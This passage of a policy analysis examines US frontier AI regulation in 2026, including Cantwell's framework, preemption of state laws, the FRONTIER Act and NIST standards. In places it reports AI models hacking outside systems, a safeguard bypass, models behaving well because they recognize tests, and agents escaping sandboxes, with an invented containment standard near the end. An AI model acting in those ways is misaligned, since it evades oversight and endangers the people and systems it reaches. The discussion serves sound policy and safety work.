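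Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, made probably the most persuasive case. He wanted industry to work out how to regulate itself and what it would need to make companies face consequences for falling short. Congress could then write some of those rules into law. He also suggested a form of certification, perhaps modeled on international standards for quality management. This approach would let lawmakers work from practices that companies had already tried, but it only works if outsiders learn the results and Congress acts on them.

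The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that also criticized Cantwell's framework, welcomed the accord with reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but cautioned that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

The accord leaves some gaps. It calls for an independent auditor but sets no common standard for the audit, so two companies with very different levels of safety could both pass. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the government and the public might never hear of a bad result. Developers that did not sign the accord have promised nothing under it. Writing for the Brookings Institution, former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler argued in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is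 not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

News about OpenAI on the day of the signing made that freedom look riskier. Basu described a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside the company saw the danger, but the company failed to respond properly. The accord addresses this by having auditors report to independent directors, not only to executives in a hurry to launch. But directors answer to shareholders, and Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, asked on the Senate floor that day whether companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would put restraint ahead of their share price.

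### The companies' own proposals

Roll Call's report on the release of Cantwell's framework included no response from the White House, Republicans or any AI company. At least two of the accord's signatories also wanted legislation, so the companies' other proposals are a better guide to their views than the accord alone.

OpenAI had set out its position in June, before the Hugging Face breach, in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The blueprint called for a national framework based on what the state safety laws had in common, a stronger CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety, and a plan to prepare the rest of the government for AI threats. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counted third-party audits and evaluations for severe risks among its most important requirements. These are fairly close to the first half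 of Cantwell's list. The institute also warned that the blueprint reads as a list of obligations, although they form a sequence and some depend on steps that OpenAI had not spelled out. Cantwell's framework has a similar problem, because nobody can audit a model against a standard that NIST has not written yet.

Gold and Wu reported that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups had been skeptical of the Senate negotiations, which they thought risked letting the industry police itself. In October, Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes Politico's account of the terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if it foresaw an imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in losses or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological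 weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

Merchant, a critic of the industry, dismissed the bill as a bad joke, but it would give the government a legal power that the accord does not. The main difference from Cantwell's plan is who bears the burden of proof. Her plan makes a developer wait until an independent audit has cleared the model, while Anthropic's lets the release go ahead unless the government can show a grave and imminent danger. That would be hard to show for a new model whose abilities nobody fully understands. The thresholds are also high enough that even the Hugging Face breach would probably not have met them.

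### Cruz's "independent judges"

Senate Republicans were less committed to purely voluntary rules than the president was. Cruz said he shared the concerns behind the recent safety warnings and was still working on the catastrophic-risk bill. But on the day of the White House meeting, he blocked a Democratic alternative.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block by objecting. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as possible.

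Cruz objected that the proposal gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He did not want Congress to legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". His concern about haste is reasonable, since the bill did not yet have a number, but his objection to closed drafting is odder because his own negotiations had produced no public text.

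"Independent judges" could mean courts or outside experts, and the two would lead to very different laws. Cruz probably meant courts, because the Senate talks reportedly included a dispute over letting the Commerce Department seek injunctions, which judges issue. In that case, officials who wanted to stop a release would have to present evidence, and the developer could answer it. Anthropic had no such chance before the June directive took its models off the market. But few judges know much about AI, and they would need to rule quickly, perhaps on classified evidence. If Cruz meant outside experts, his position was closer to Cantwell's proposal for independent auditors than the exchange with Warner suggests.

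Cruz's second condition was a single federal standard to address what he called a "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Like the White House, he described the issue as an economic and ideological race with China.

Both themes go back to the "light-touch" framework that Cruz published in September 2025, which Nextgov/FCW's *Cruz unveils new AI framework as blueprint for future legislation* (2025) describes as a plan for making American AI the global standard. Its five pillars were innovation and growth, free speech, preventing a patchwork of burdensome rules, stopping harmful uses such as scams, and human dignity. The accompanying SANDBOX Act would have let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations, for two years at a time, if they listed the foreseeable risks and explained why the benefits outweighed them. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*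 reported that the industry group NetChoice praised the bill, while the consumer group Public Citizen said it would give companies "hall passes" from rules that protect the public. The free-speech pillar included an overhaul of NIST's goals for AI, so Cruz was proposing to rein in the agency that Cantwell now wants to write binding standards. None of the pillars dealt directly with catastrophic risk. By September 2026 Cruz was helping to draft a bill on it, but he still wanted to limit regulators and override state laws.

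### Thune's bill

Thune called the bill he was drafting with Klobuchar and Cruz the "right approach" but wondered aloud whether it would gain support. Aides told Roll Call that it built on the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which he and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress, when Cantwell was chair. That bill would have had companies certify for themselves that their highest-risk systems met federal standards. If the new bill kept that mechanism, it would rely on the kind of self-certification that Cantwell had argued against over the summer.

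Thune's support mattered because the majority leader largely controls what reaches the Senate floor. But his deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, said in mid-September that he did not see a solution ready for a vote, citing the short timetable and other priorities. Republicans also disagreed on substance. Hawley argued in the Washington Post on September 29 that national security required mandatory testing of models before deployment, a position closer to Cantwell's than to Cruz's.

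Cantwell was still outside the negotiations on Majority Leader Thune's bill when she published her framework. She could therefore set out what she wanted without defending a compromise, but she had no direct say in the bill's text.

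## The Cato Institute's critique and the dispute over state laws

The Cato Institute responded on its blog on October 9, two days after Cantwell published her framework. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) accepted that a federal AI framework could do consumers and industry some good, but only as "a unifying, preemptive statute", one that displaces state laws on the same subject. He argued that the United States had already learned from other digital technologies that a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

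Saying that a federal framework could help at all is a real concession for a libertarian think tank. But Londono goes too far in making the whole benefit depend on preemption. If a federal audit stopped a company from releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen, people would be safer whether or not California also required paperwork. His argument works better as a warning about the burden on developers. A law that added NIST standards and a federal audit without removing any state rules would leave developers with more sets of duties than they have now.

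### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject, even if it has few federal rules to replace theirs. When a statute has no clause about state law, judges have to work out what Congress intended. They normally set a state law aside if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to do. Occasionally they decide that federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law.

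A federal law can therefore act as a floor or as a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. Federal law on airline fares is a ceiling, since states can't add price rules. Londono's unifying statute would have to be close to a ceiling, because a floor would let each state add different requirements.

Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can preempt state law in this way. The accord that Trump and six companies signed in September had no effect on California's statute. Republicans who want to override state laws therefore need a bill, and AI & Tech Brief estimated in March that they would have to win over at least seven Senate Democrats. Preemption was the most valuable thing Democrats could offer in a negotiation, which helps explain why so much of the argument about federal AI law has been about the states.

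### How far the state laws differ

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of the largest models. Like the other two state laws, it requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also lists internal governance systems and whistleblower protections among the law's requirements. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reported that New York had already replicated the law.

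Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, compared the state laws with a federal proposal in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) and called the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially identical". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) linked several states' shift in emphasis from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier and tougher California bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that includes a Michigan bill.

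The laws differ in places. Illinois also requires outside audits, although its law does not explicitly let any agency write detailed rules for them. New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to write rules. California's law is lighter, and Bullock complains that xAI complies with it by publishing a framework that describes the company's practices in little detail. The states also set different deadlines for reporting incidents.

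For the most part, though, a developer can publish the same safety framework in all three states, so the patchwork of state rules on catastrophic risk was limited in 2026. It could grow as audits are introduced. Illinois will have audits, and California plans to designate its own verification organizations from 2028. If each state accepted only auditors it had approved, a company might have to put the same model through several audits and deal with auditors who disagreed. Londono's argument is therefore more convincing as a forecast about frontier safety rules than as a description of the current ones.

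It describes the rest of AI law better. States have passed laws on chatbots that talk to children, on the data companies use for training, and on software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. These laws have less in common and apply to many more companies, some of them small. Data privacy is the obvious precedent. Congress has never passed a comprehensive privacy law, and around twenty states have written their own. But Congress failed partly because its members could not agree on preemption, so the precedent is also a reason not to delay a federal law until that question is settled.

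Another objection to state laws would apply even if compliance cost nothing. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accuse legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing their will on the rest of the country. A company that releases one model nationwide will usually build it to satisfy the strictest large state, and people in Ohio can't vote for California's legislators. Writers with quite different sympathies agree about the effect. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), finds that California's choices in implementing SB 53 have consequences across the United States and abroad.

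This is a good argument for Congress to legislate but a poor one for stopping the states before it does, since people in Ohio would then have no law at all. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening to protect their citizens and perhaps a moral duty to do so.

### What a patchwork costs a developer

There is little direct evidence on what the state frontier laws cost, because the oldest of them took effect only in January 2026, but overlapping cybersecurity rules offer a comparison. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director's *Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization RFI Summary* (2024) summarizes what companies said about those rules. A financial industry council reported that many of its members' security chiefs spent between 30 and more than 50 percent of their time on regulatory compliance. Respondents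 also said that complying with several sets of rules aimed at the same risk had left them with less to spend on security.

That second finding is the best support for Londono's word "self-defeating". An AI developer has a limited number of people who understand how its models fail, and an engineer who spends a week fitting the same test results into a third state's form can't use that week to run new tests. But the comparison with banks makes his case look stronger than it is. The figures come from the regulated companies, which have an incentive to complain, and include all compliance work, even the useful part. Banks also answer to many federal, state and foreign regulators, while a frontier developer in 2026 had three similar state laws to follow.

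Compliance costs are a smaller problem for these companies. The heaviest duties in the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply only to developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. If complying with the state laws took such a company fifty full-time employees at $400,000 each, probably an overestimate, it would cost $60 million over the three years, or 0.6 percent of the minimum spending. Differing state laws could be a much bigger problem for a startup that sells hiring software in thirty states, but frontier safety laws don't apply to it.

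Delay could be more serious. If two states required different audits before release, the slower audit would determine the release date for the whole country. None of the three laws required an audit before release in 2026, but Cantwell's framework would, and a state might copy that requirement.

Regulators can also reduce duplication without preemption. Many of the companies that answered the cyber director complained of a lack of reciprocity, meaning that one regulator would not accept work a company had already done for another. They also wanted regulators to align their rules with a shared approach such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. A state could accept a federal AI audit as proof of compliance with its own law without losing any of its authority.

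### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan proposed the three-year suspension of state laws in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft they released in early June. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and had tried for months to find a Democratic partner. In return for preemption, Trahan got federal transparency rules, independent auditing and $100 million a year for CAISI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

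Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written. He objected to one phrase in the draft, which would have displaced for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft exempted laws that apply to everyone and "post-deployment activities", but it defined development broadly, to include training a model, adjusting it afterwards, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy.

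Small differences in wording can greatly change which state laws are displaced. A clause that displaces state laws "relating to" AI would cover almost any state law that mentions AI. The federal law on spam email displaces only state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a judge can start with the text of the state law. No existing preemption law uses "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. Bullock expects them to look at what a state law does in practice, regardless of how the state has labelled it.

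He relies partly on a Supreme Court case about California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law prevented the state from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so it banned the sales instead. The court struck down the ban because it effectively controlled slaughterhouse operations, and because any state could otherwise avoid federal preemption by regulating sales.

An AI law could fail in the same way. A state might forbid companies to offer children a chatbot that discusses self-harm in certain ways. The law's text would regulate a product already on the market, but if a company could comply only by retraining the model, a judge could decide that the law really regulates development. Bullock thinks the draft might therefore have displaced child-safety laws such as Idaho's, and would almost certainly have displaced parts of a Texas law that bans developing AI to produce child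 sexual abuse material.

He worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. States would probably want stronger rules in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the models improved, and the draft would have blocked them. Congress might not fill the gap, since states have found it far easier to pass AI laws. Supporters could reply that three years is a short time and that the deadline would force Congress to return to the subject. But a lot can change in three years. In 2026, the government's export controls came about two months after the announcement of Mythos.

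Bullock does agree with Londono that the federal government should be doing this work. He argues that no state can match its expertise or its experience running complicated regulatory programs. If Illinois runs an auditing system alone, auditors could compete to give AI companies the least trouble, because the companies choose and pay them. He would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting with strong federal rules on the same subjects.

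### What the FRONTIER Act would preempt

Obernolte and Trahan's next bill came close to that exchange. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Trahan's office with a text dated July 22, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks, including a developer's safety practices and test results
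- audits and verification by outsiders, where these concern catastrophic risks
- reports to government about safety and security incidents

States could still pass general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own governments' use of AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. Most of the other state laws on Bullock's list would probably survive, including the ones about children.

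States would also keep a role in enforcement. California, for example, would lose the power to write these rules but could still sue companies for breaking the federal ones. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. They would have to notify the US attorney general and couldn't sue over violations he had already taken to court.

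The clause is much narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has its own problems, one of which is that it has no expiry date. The draft would have blocked a wide range of state laws, but only for three years. This clause would last until Congress repealed or amended it. Bullock's fear that Congress will lock in a 2026 law and never improve it applies more strongly to these three subjects.

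The bill also protects more companies from state rules than it regulates. Its federal duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only the biggest spenders would need a licensed verifier (the independent auditor described in the bill). The ban on state rules covers developers of any AI model. If a small company trained a specialized model for designing viruses with far less computing power, federal law would not require an audit, and the state could not require one either. A judge might avoid this result by pointing to the word "frontier" in the bill's headings, but Congress could easily make the two definitions match. The summary mentions a power to raise the federal thresholds by rule but not one to lower them, so the gap could grow.

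Illinois would also be unable to enforce its audit requirement for perhaps eighteen months before the federal one applied. The preemption section has no delayed start, but officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first license to hire a verifier.

The meaning of "new" could be disputed in court. The sponsors plainly mean to displace the three existing laws, but California could argue that duties it imposed in 2025 are not new. And since the clause covers disclosure, auditing and reporting, it does not obviously stop a state from banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models. The state could then require models to be safe but could not make a company publish its tests or admit an auditor. A court might decide that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme, but the sponsors would do better to settle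 the point themselves.

### ARI's conditions

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts preemption on stricter terms. In its list of minimum conditions for a federal law, ARI argued that a weak bill should not displace any state law on frontier AI. A strong one, it said, should displace only state rules on the specific task Congress has taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks, and courts should resolve any doubt in favor of the states. States should keep their full authority until Congress "enacts and implements" a strong framework. Under that condition, Illinois could keep enforcing its audits until federal audits began.

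A few days later, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposed a different mechanism, "compliance equivalence". Obeying the federal law would count as obeying a state law only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. For example, a developer that filed a safety framework meeting federal standards would also satisfy a California law requiring a similar but less demanding framework. The developer would still have to test whether its model can manipulate voters if New York required that test and federal law had no equivalent.

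This would remove most of the duplication that companies complain about and keep the differences between states. It would not satisfy Londono, because states could still go beyond the federal minimum and the strictest large state would still have great influence. It would also create some uncertainty about whether two duties are equivalent, and a company that guessed wrong would be breaking state law. Judges would probably have to decide many of these questions, at least in the first few years.

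ARI adds two more safeguards. People harmed by an AI system could still sue its developer under state law, even if the developer had complied with the federal law and passed its audit. The whole regulatory system would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date makes sense because companies that had won preemption in exchange for a weak law would otherwise have little reason to support a stronger one.

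ARI would let states go further, but that fits poorly with audits before release. One demanding national audit is better than several overlapping ones, because the same few qualified auditors would have to do them all. A reasonable compromise would make the federal audit exclusive once it is running and leave states free to add disclosure requirements, which cost a large developer very little. The National Governors Association's proposal, which Stanciuc reported in November, is somewhat similar in that the governors were willing to let federal law deal with national risks.

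### Where Cantwell stands

Cantwell's framework appears to leave the question of preemption open. None of its six principles has state law in its title, the standards described in the Senate Commerce Committee release don't address it, and Roll Call's account mentions no preemption clause. The framework does include federal help for states in protecting essential services.

If Congress turned the framework into law without addressing state laws, courts would probably leave most state rules in place. A company can publish a safety framework in California and also pass a federal audit, so the two requirements don't conflict. In practice, Cantwell's standards would be a minimum that states could exceed, and companies would face the extra layer of rules that Londono warned about.

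Her record suggests she left the matter out for a reason. While Congress was considering the 2025 budget bill, PYMNTS (2025) reported that it would bar states from regulating AI developers for ten years. The bill offered no federal safety rules in exchange. Cantwell helped defeat the moratorium in the Senate. AI & Tech Brief described her as the lead Democratic negotiator on AI both times Republicans attempted preemption that year, and reported that she dealt with House Majority Leader Steve Scalise on the issue.

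Cantwell was more open in March 2026, when she supported a federal standard in answer to a question about a White House plan for a uniform national one. She said the plan "identifies key areas to address", and she had met Kratsios a few weeks earlier to discuss it. But she did not endorse any of its provisions, and by September she was again warning against displacing state laws with a weak federal standard.

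Cantwell has accepted preemption before when she thought the federal law was strong enough. In 2024, as chair of the Commerce Committee, she drafted a national privacy bill with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would have overridden most state comprehensive privacy laws and, in return, given people strong federal rights, including a right to sue. It never passed, but it is better evidence of what she would agree to than her opposition to the moratorium, under which states would have given up their laws and received nothing in return.

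Cantwell has not said what she would want in exchange for overriding state laws on frontier AI. The Senate negotiators' draft offered one possible bargain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would override state AI laws, give the government power to block unsafe models, and impose a duty of care on developers. The draft apparently lacked the binding NIST standards and compulsory audit that Cantwell wants. After the November election, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, pointed out that any bill would also have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Cantwell will probably have to offer the White House something to get her audit into law, and a single national rule on catastrophic risk would be a smaller concession than weakening the audit.

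## Should safety standards be mandatory, and should NIST write them?

Under the first of Cantwell's six principles, NIST would write federal safety standards for frontier AI, and developers would have to meet them. The audit she wants depends on this principle. Writing mandatory standards would be a new role for NIST, and supporting them is a change of position for Cantwell.

### What NIST would write

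Under the first clause in the Senate Commerce Committee release, NIST would write "clear, transparent, measurable, risk-based standards" for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. "Measurable" is the most demanding of these adjectives. Two inspectors can disagree about whether a company took reasonable care, but they should agree on whether a model refused 99 out of 100 requests for help with a listed pathogen. "Risk-based" means the requirements become stricter as the possible harm grows.

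A standard can be based on risk without being easy to measure. In the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan define acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. This is very hard to measure because somebody would have to put a value on future medical discoveries and compare it with the chance of a pandemic. A separate proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is closer to what Cantwell describes. NIST and several other agencies would sort models into hazard levels, each with its own safeguards, much as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities.

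The second clause requires the standards to address AI-enabled cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and the potential loss of human control. They must also address automated improvement and the escape of agents from test environments. Most of these risks are familiar from US state bills. CSIS found that all the bills it compared cover cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and that most also cover loss of control.

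NIST would find some of these risks much easier to measure than others. For cyberattacks, testers can give a model a set of software flaws and count how many it exploits. For biological weapons, they can compare how far novices get with and without the model's help. Loss of control is harder to measure. It depends more on what a model does when nobody is directing it, and a model may behave well in a test because it recognizes the test. Automated improvement, or recursive self-improvement, is harder still. A developer can measure how much of its research AI systems do without human direction, but nobody knows what share is dangerous. NIST could probably write useful tests for the first two risks fairly soon. Its early standards for the other two would mostly have to govern how developers work.

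The third clause would make safeguards proportionate to risk, with "heightened review and oversight" for systems that show dangerous capabilities or could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls. NIST would have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ mainly in their safeguards, so testing without safeguards would put both under heightened review, while testing the finished products might put only Mythos 5 under it. The June bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is a good reason to test without them, at least when deciding how closely to review a model.

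### Standards for open-source models

The framework also calls for specialized standards for open-source models, its term for models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. NIST would have to reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse and give developers the guidance they need "to accelerate U.S. leadership of the open-source ecosystem".

Separate rules make sense for models with published parameters because developers lose control of them on release. Anthropic could withdraw and repair Fable 5 in June, but if it had published the parameters, it could not have done this for copies people had already downloaded. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests. NIST would therefore need to test what a model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. It could also test whether earlier precautions, such as leaving dangerous biology out of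 the training data, still work after retraining.

Such a test, applied strictly, might stop American companies from publishing their most capable models. Outside researchers would then be unable to examine those models closely, and hospitals and universities that want to keep their data on their own machines would have fewer models to choose from. Foreign developers could keep publishing theirs, and Americans could download them.

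One compromise would be to judge an open-source model by what it adds to those already available. If attackers can get the same help from an existing download, blocking a new one achieves little. Anthropic made a similar argument about the Fable 5 bypass. But each new model raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small, individually acceptable steps could end with a very dangerous model in public hands. NIST would therefore also need a fixed upper limit. Cantwell's release does not specify whether "specialized" standards would be stricter or lighter than the ordinary ones, and one of its two aims favors stricter standards while the other favors lighter ones.

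### Cantwell's earlier bills

Cantwell's first Future of AI Innovation Act, in 2024, relied on voluntary cooperation. The AI Safety Institute would have developed "voluntary guidelines and standards" with companies and federal agencies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*. The 2026 version, S. 3952, kept that approach for the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported that the center would also develop benchmarks and transparency guidelines with industry.

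S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, is more restrictive than the word "voluntary" suggests. The center would assess AI systems using information that was public or that companies chose to provide. NIST would support consensus-based technical standards for testing, which in practice gives the companies a large say. The relevant section of the bill would give NIST's director no new enforcement authority. Only the company and the center could see information that the company provided and marked as confidential.

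The bill's list of risks was also shorter. The bill directed the center to examine ways to protect AI systems from cyberattacks and to prevent the use of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The center's listed functions do not mention loss of control, self-improvement or agents escaping from tests. In October, Cantwell included all three among the risks that standards must address.

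Like Cantwell, ARI changed its position. Its president, Brad Carson, endorsed S. 3952 in the Senate Commerce Committee's February release, and ARI published a plan for binding standards in August. But the industry groups TechNet and the Business Software Alliance also supported the February bill, and Cantwell can't assume they would accept compulsory standards.

The earlier bills are still useful to Cantwell's plan. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon works the same way whether it is voluntary or mandatory. S. 3952 would also have created testbeds with the national laboratories and expanded the authority to hire technical experts, and a mandatory system would need both.

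### The case for binding standards, and against them

The main argument for binding standards is that a company can drop a voluntary one when it becomes expensive. A developer that spends an extra month on safety also risks losing customers to one that doesn't, and a common rule would reduce that risk.

Binding standards could also protect developers from the government. Bullock argues that when the government acted against Anthropic in June, it was apparently caught by surprise and resorted to legal powers not designed for frontier AI. With a published standard, a company would know beforehand what it had to do and could cite the standard if officials objected later.

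The best argument against binding standards is that the science of AI safety testing is young. If NIST chooses a poor test, every developer must spend time on it, and some will train their models to pass it without making them much safer. Voluntary standards let companies try different methods and drop those that fail. The argument is more persuasive for loss of control, where good tests barely exist, than for cyberattacks. It also supports starting with a few binding requirements and adding others as the methods improve, which Cantwell's framework would allow.

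### Is NIST the right agency?

Bullock describes NIST as "nonregulatory", and its standards usually become compulsory only when someone else requires them. For example, the secretary of commerce can make NIST's encryption standards for federal computer systems binding on agencies, and companies that want to sell to those agencies then have to follow them. Congress could take the same approach to frontier AI, with NIST writing the standards and another official turning them into rules. A possible candidate is the under secretary of commerce for AI security, a post that the FRONTIER Act would create, according to *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation.

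The June draft of the Great American AI Act would instead have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it broad power to make rules. Either way, Congress would need to state the agency's powers explicitly because, as Bullock points out, courts have become skeptical of agencies that claim broad powers under vague statutes.

Companies talk openly to NIST partly because it can't punish them, which is a practical reason to keep it separate from the enforcer. By June 2026, according to CSIS, NIST's CAISI had agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. If a bad result could lead to a penalty, a company's lawyers would want to check what its engineers told the testers. Separation would only partly solve this problem, since the enforcer would eventually need to see some of the results.

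NIST has the measurement expertise that a measurable standard requires, and OpenAI, for one, wanted CAISI, a center within NIST, to have the leading role. But NIST's AI work covers much more than catastrophic risk. Bennet (2026) reported in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that a program NIST started in July would begin with quantum science, genomics and public safety.

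One rival bill would put the Energy Department in charge of testing, because the department and its national laboratories hold much of the government's knowledge of weapons. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would attack models as a determined adversary might, then use the results to develop containment protocols and inform future standards. Cantwell would have NIST write the standards "in coordination with other relevant federal agencies", which seems a better fit for risks that range from pathogens to runaway software. Some details of the standards would still have to stay secret, because publishing the exact questions a model must not answer about a nerve agent would help people who want to make one.

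**Staffing** is NIST's biggest weakness. In the Senate Commerce Committee's February release, the Software & Information Industry Association said that Britain's AI Security Institute had ten times the staff and funding. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

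Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had advanced a bill by Obernolte to put the center into law and authorize its funding. The $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act is a large sum for a small center, but a developer that barely met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would spend about 33 times as much. Bullock argues that the government can't build this kind of expertise in days or even months, so it should start before the expertise is needed.

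**Speed.** NIST took about two years to produce its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework after Congress asked for one, and nearly eight to run a competition for new encryption methods and publish the first standards. By comparison, Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give the agencies six months to publish their hazard levels. They could meet that deadline by building on tests that CAISI and the companies already use, but they would have little time to check whether the tests work.

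In her last clause, Cantwell asks for regular updates "as AI evolves" but doesn't set an interval. The law could separate the parts that should change slowly from those that must change fast. For instance, a formal rule might require every developer to test whether its models provide help with biological weapons, while NIST revises the test every few months.

NIST also answers to the commerce secretary, who in 2026 was Howard Lutnick. Bullock writes that Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. A secretary with those views could approve weak standards or delay strong ones for years. Any agency under the president's control would have this problem, and Congress could limit it by setting deadlines and a minimum level of protection in the statute.

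### ARI's minimum standards for company frameworks

ARI's August blueprint has a different starting point. Each developer would keep writing its own safety framework, as the state laws already require, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for an adequate one. The frameworks would have to cover five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
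- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, such as large foreign influence campaigns
- autonomy, including loss of control

For each area, a developer would explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would also specify which test results would require it to act and the point at which it must notify the government. ARI would let the regulator add areas but not remove the original five. The technical requirements could change if safety research found a better method, but the level of protection could never fall.

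Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards once its model can carry out a complete cyberattack without help. It can publish that promise and still comply with current state laws. Under ARI's plan, the regulator could decide that this is too late and require safeguards once the model can carry out most of an attack. The developer would still choose its own tests and safeguards, provided it could defend them.

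This makes good use of the companies' knowledge and leaves room for different methods. ARI insists, though, that the regulator should write the standards, with developers only giving input. If one company shows that more is feasible, the minimum could rise for the rest. But results would be harder to compare. If five developers test for the same danger in five ways, the regulator has to understand all five, and needs nearly as much expertise as it would to write a test itself.

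Cantwell's standards could include rules of this kind, since her third clause refers to risk-management requirements. The two plans differ more over which agency should regulate. ARI would leave the job to the Commerce Department or divide it among several bodies, rather than make NIST the regulator. CAISI would provide technical analysis.

ARI also proposed an emergency power for dangers that emerge faster than anyone can update a standard. Named senior officials could order a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Cantwell's first principle contains no such power. Without one, officials facing a danger that the standards don't cover might again use export controls.

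### Illustration: an agent that leaves its sandbox

Escapes from test environments illustrate how much detail a measurable standard needs. After the Hugging Face breach, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add explicit containment guidelines to the FRONTIER Act. According to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), he said the bill assumed that companies would do a lot on containment.

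The table below is an invented example. Neither NIST nor Cantwell has proposed these requirements or numbers.

| What the standard must settle | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| What counts as an escape | The agent reaches a machine, account or file outside an approved list, or contacts other agents by an unapproved route, even if it causes no damage |
| How to test for it | Testers plant weaknesses in the sandbox and run the agent with its normal tools, in groups as large as the developer plans to use |
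| The pass mark | No escapes in 3,000 runs |
| Backup containment | A second barrier, with no connection to the internet, surrounds the sandbox |
| Response | An alarm sounds within one minute, and staff can stop every copy within five |

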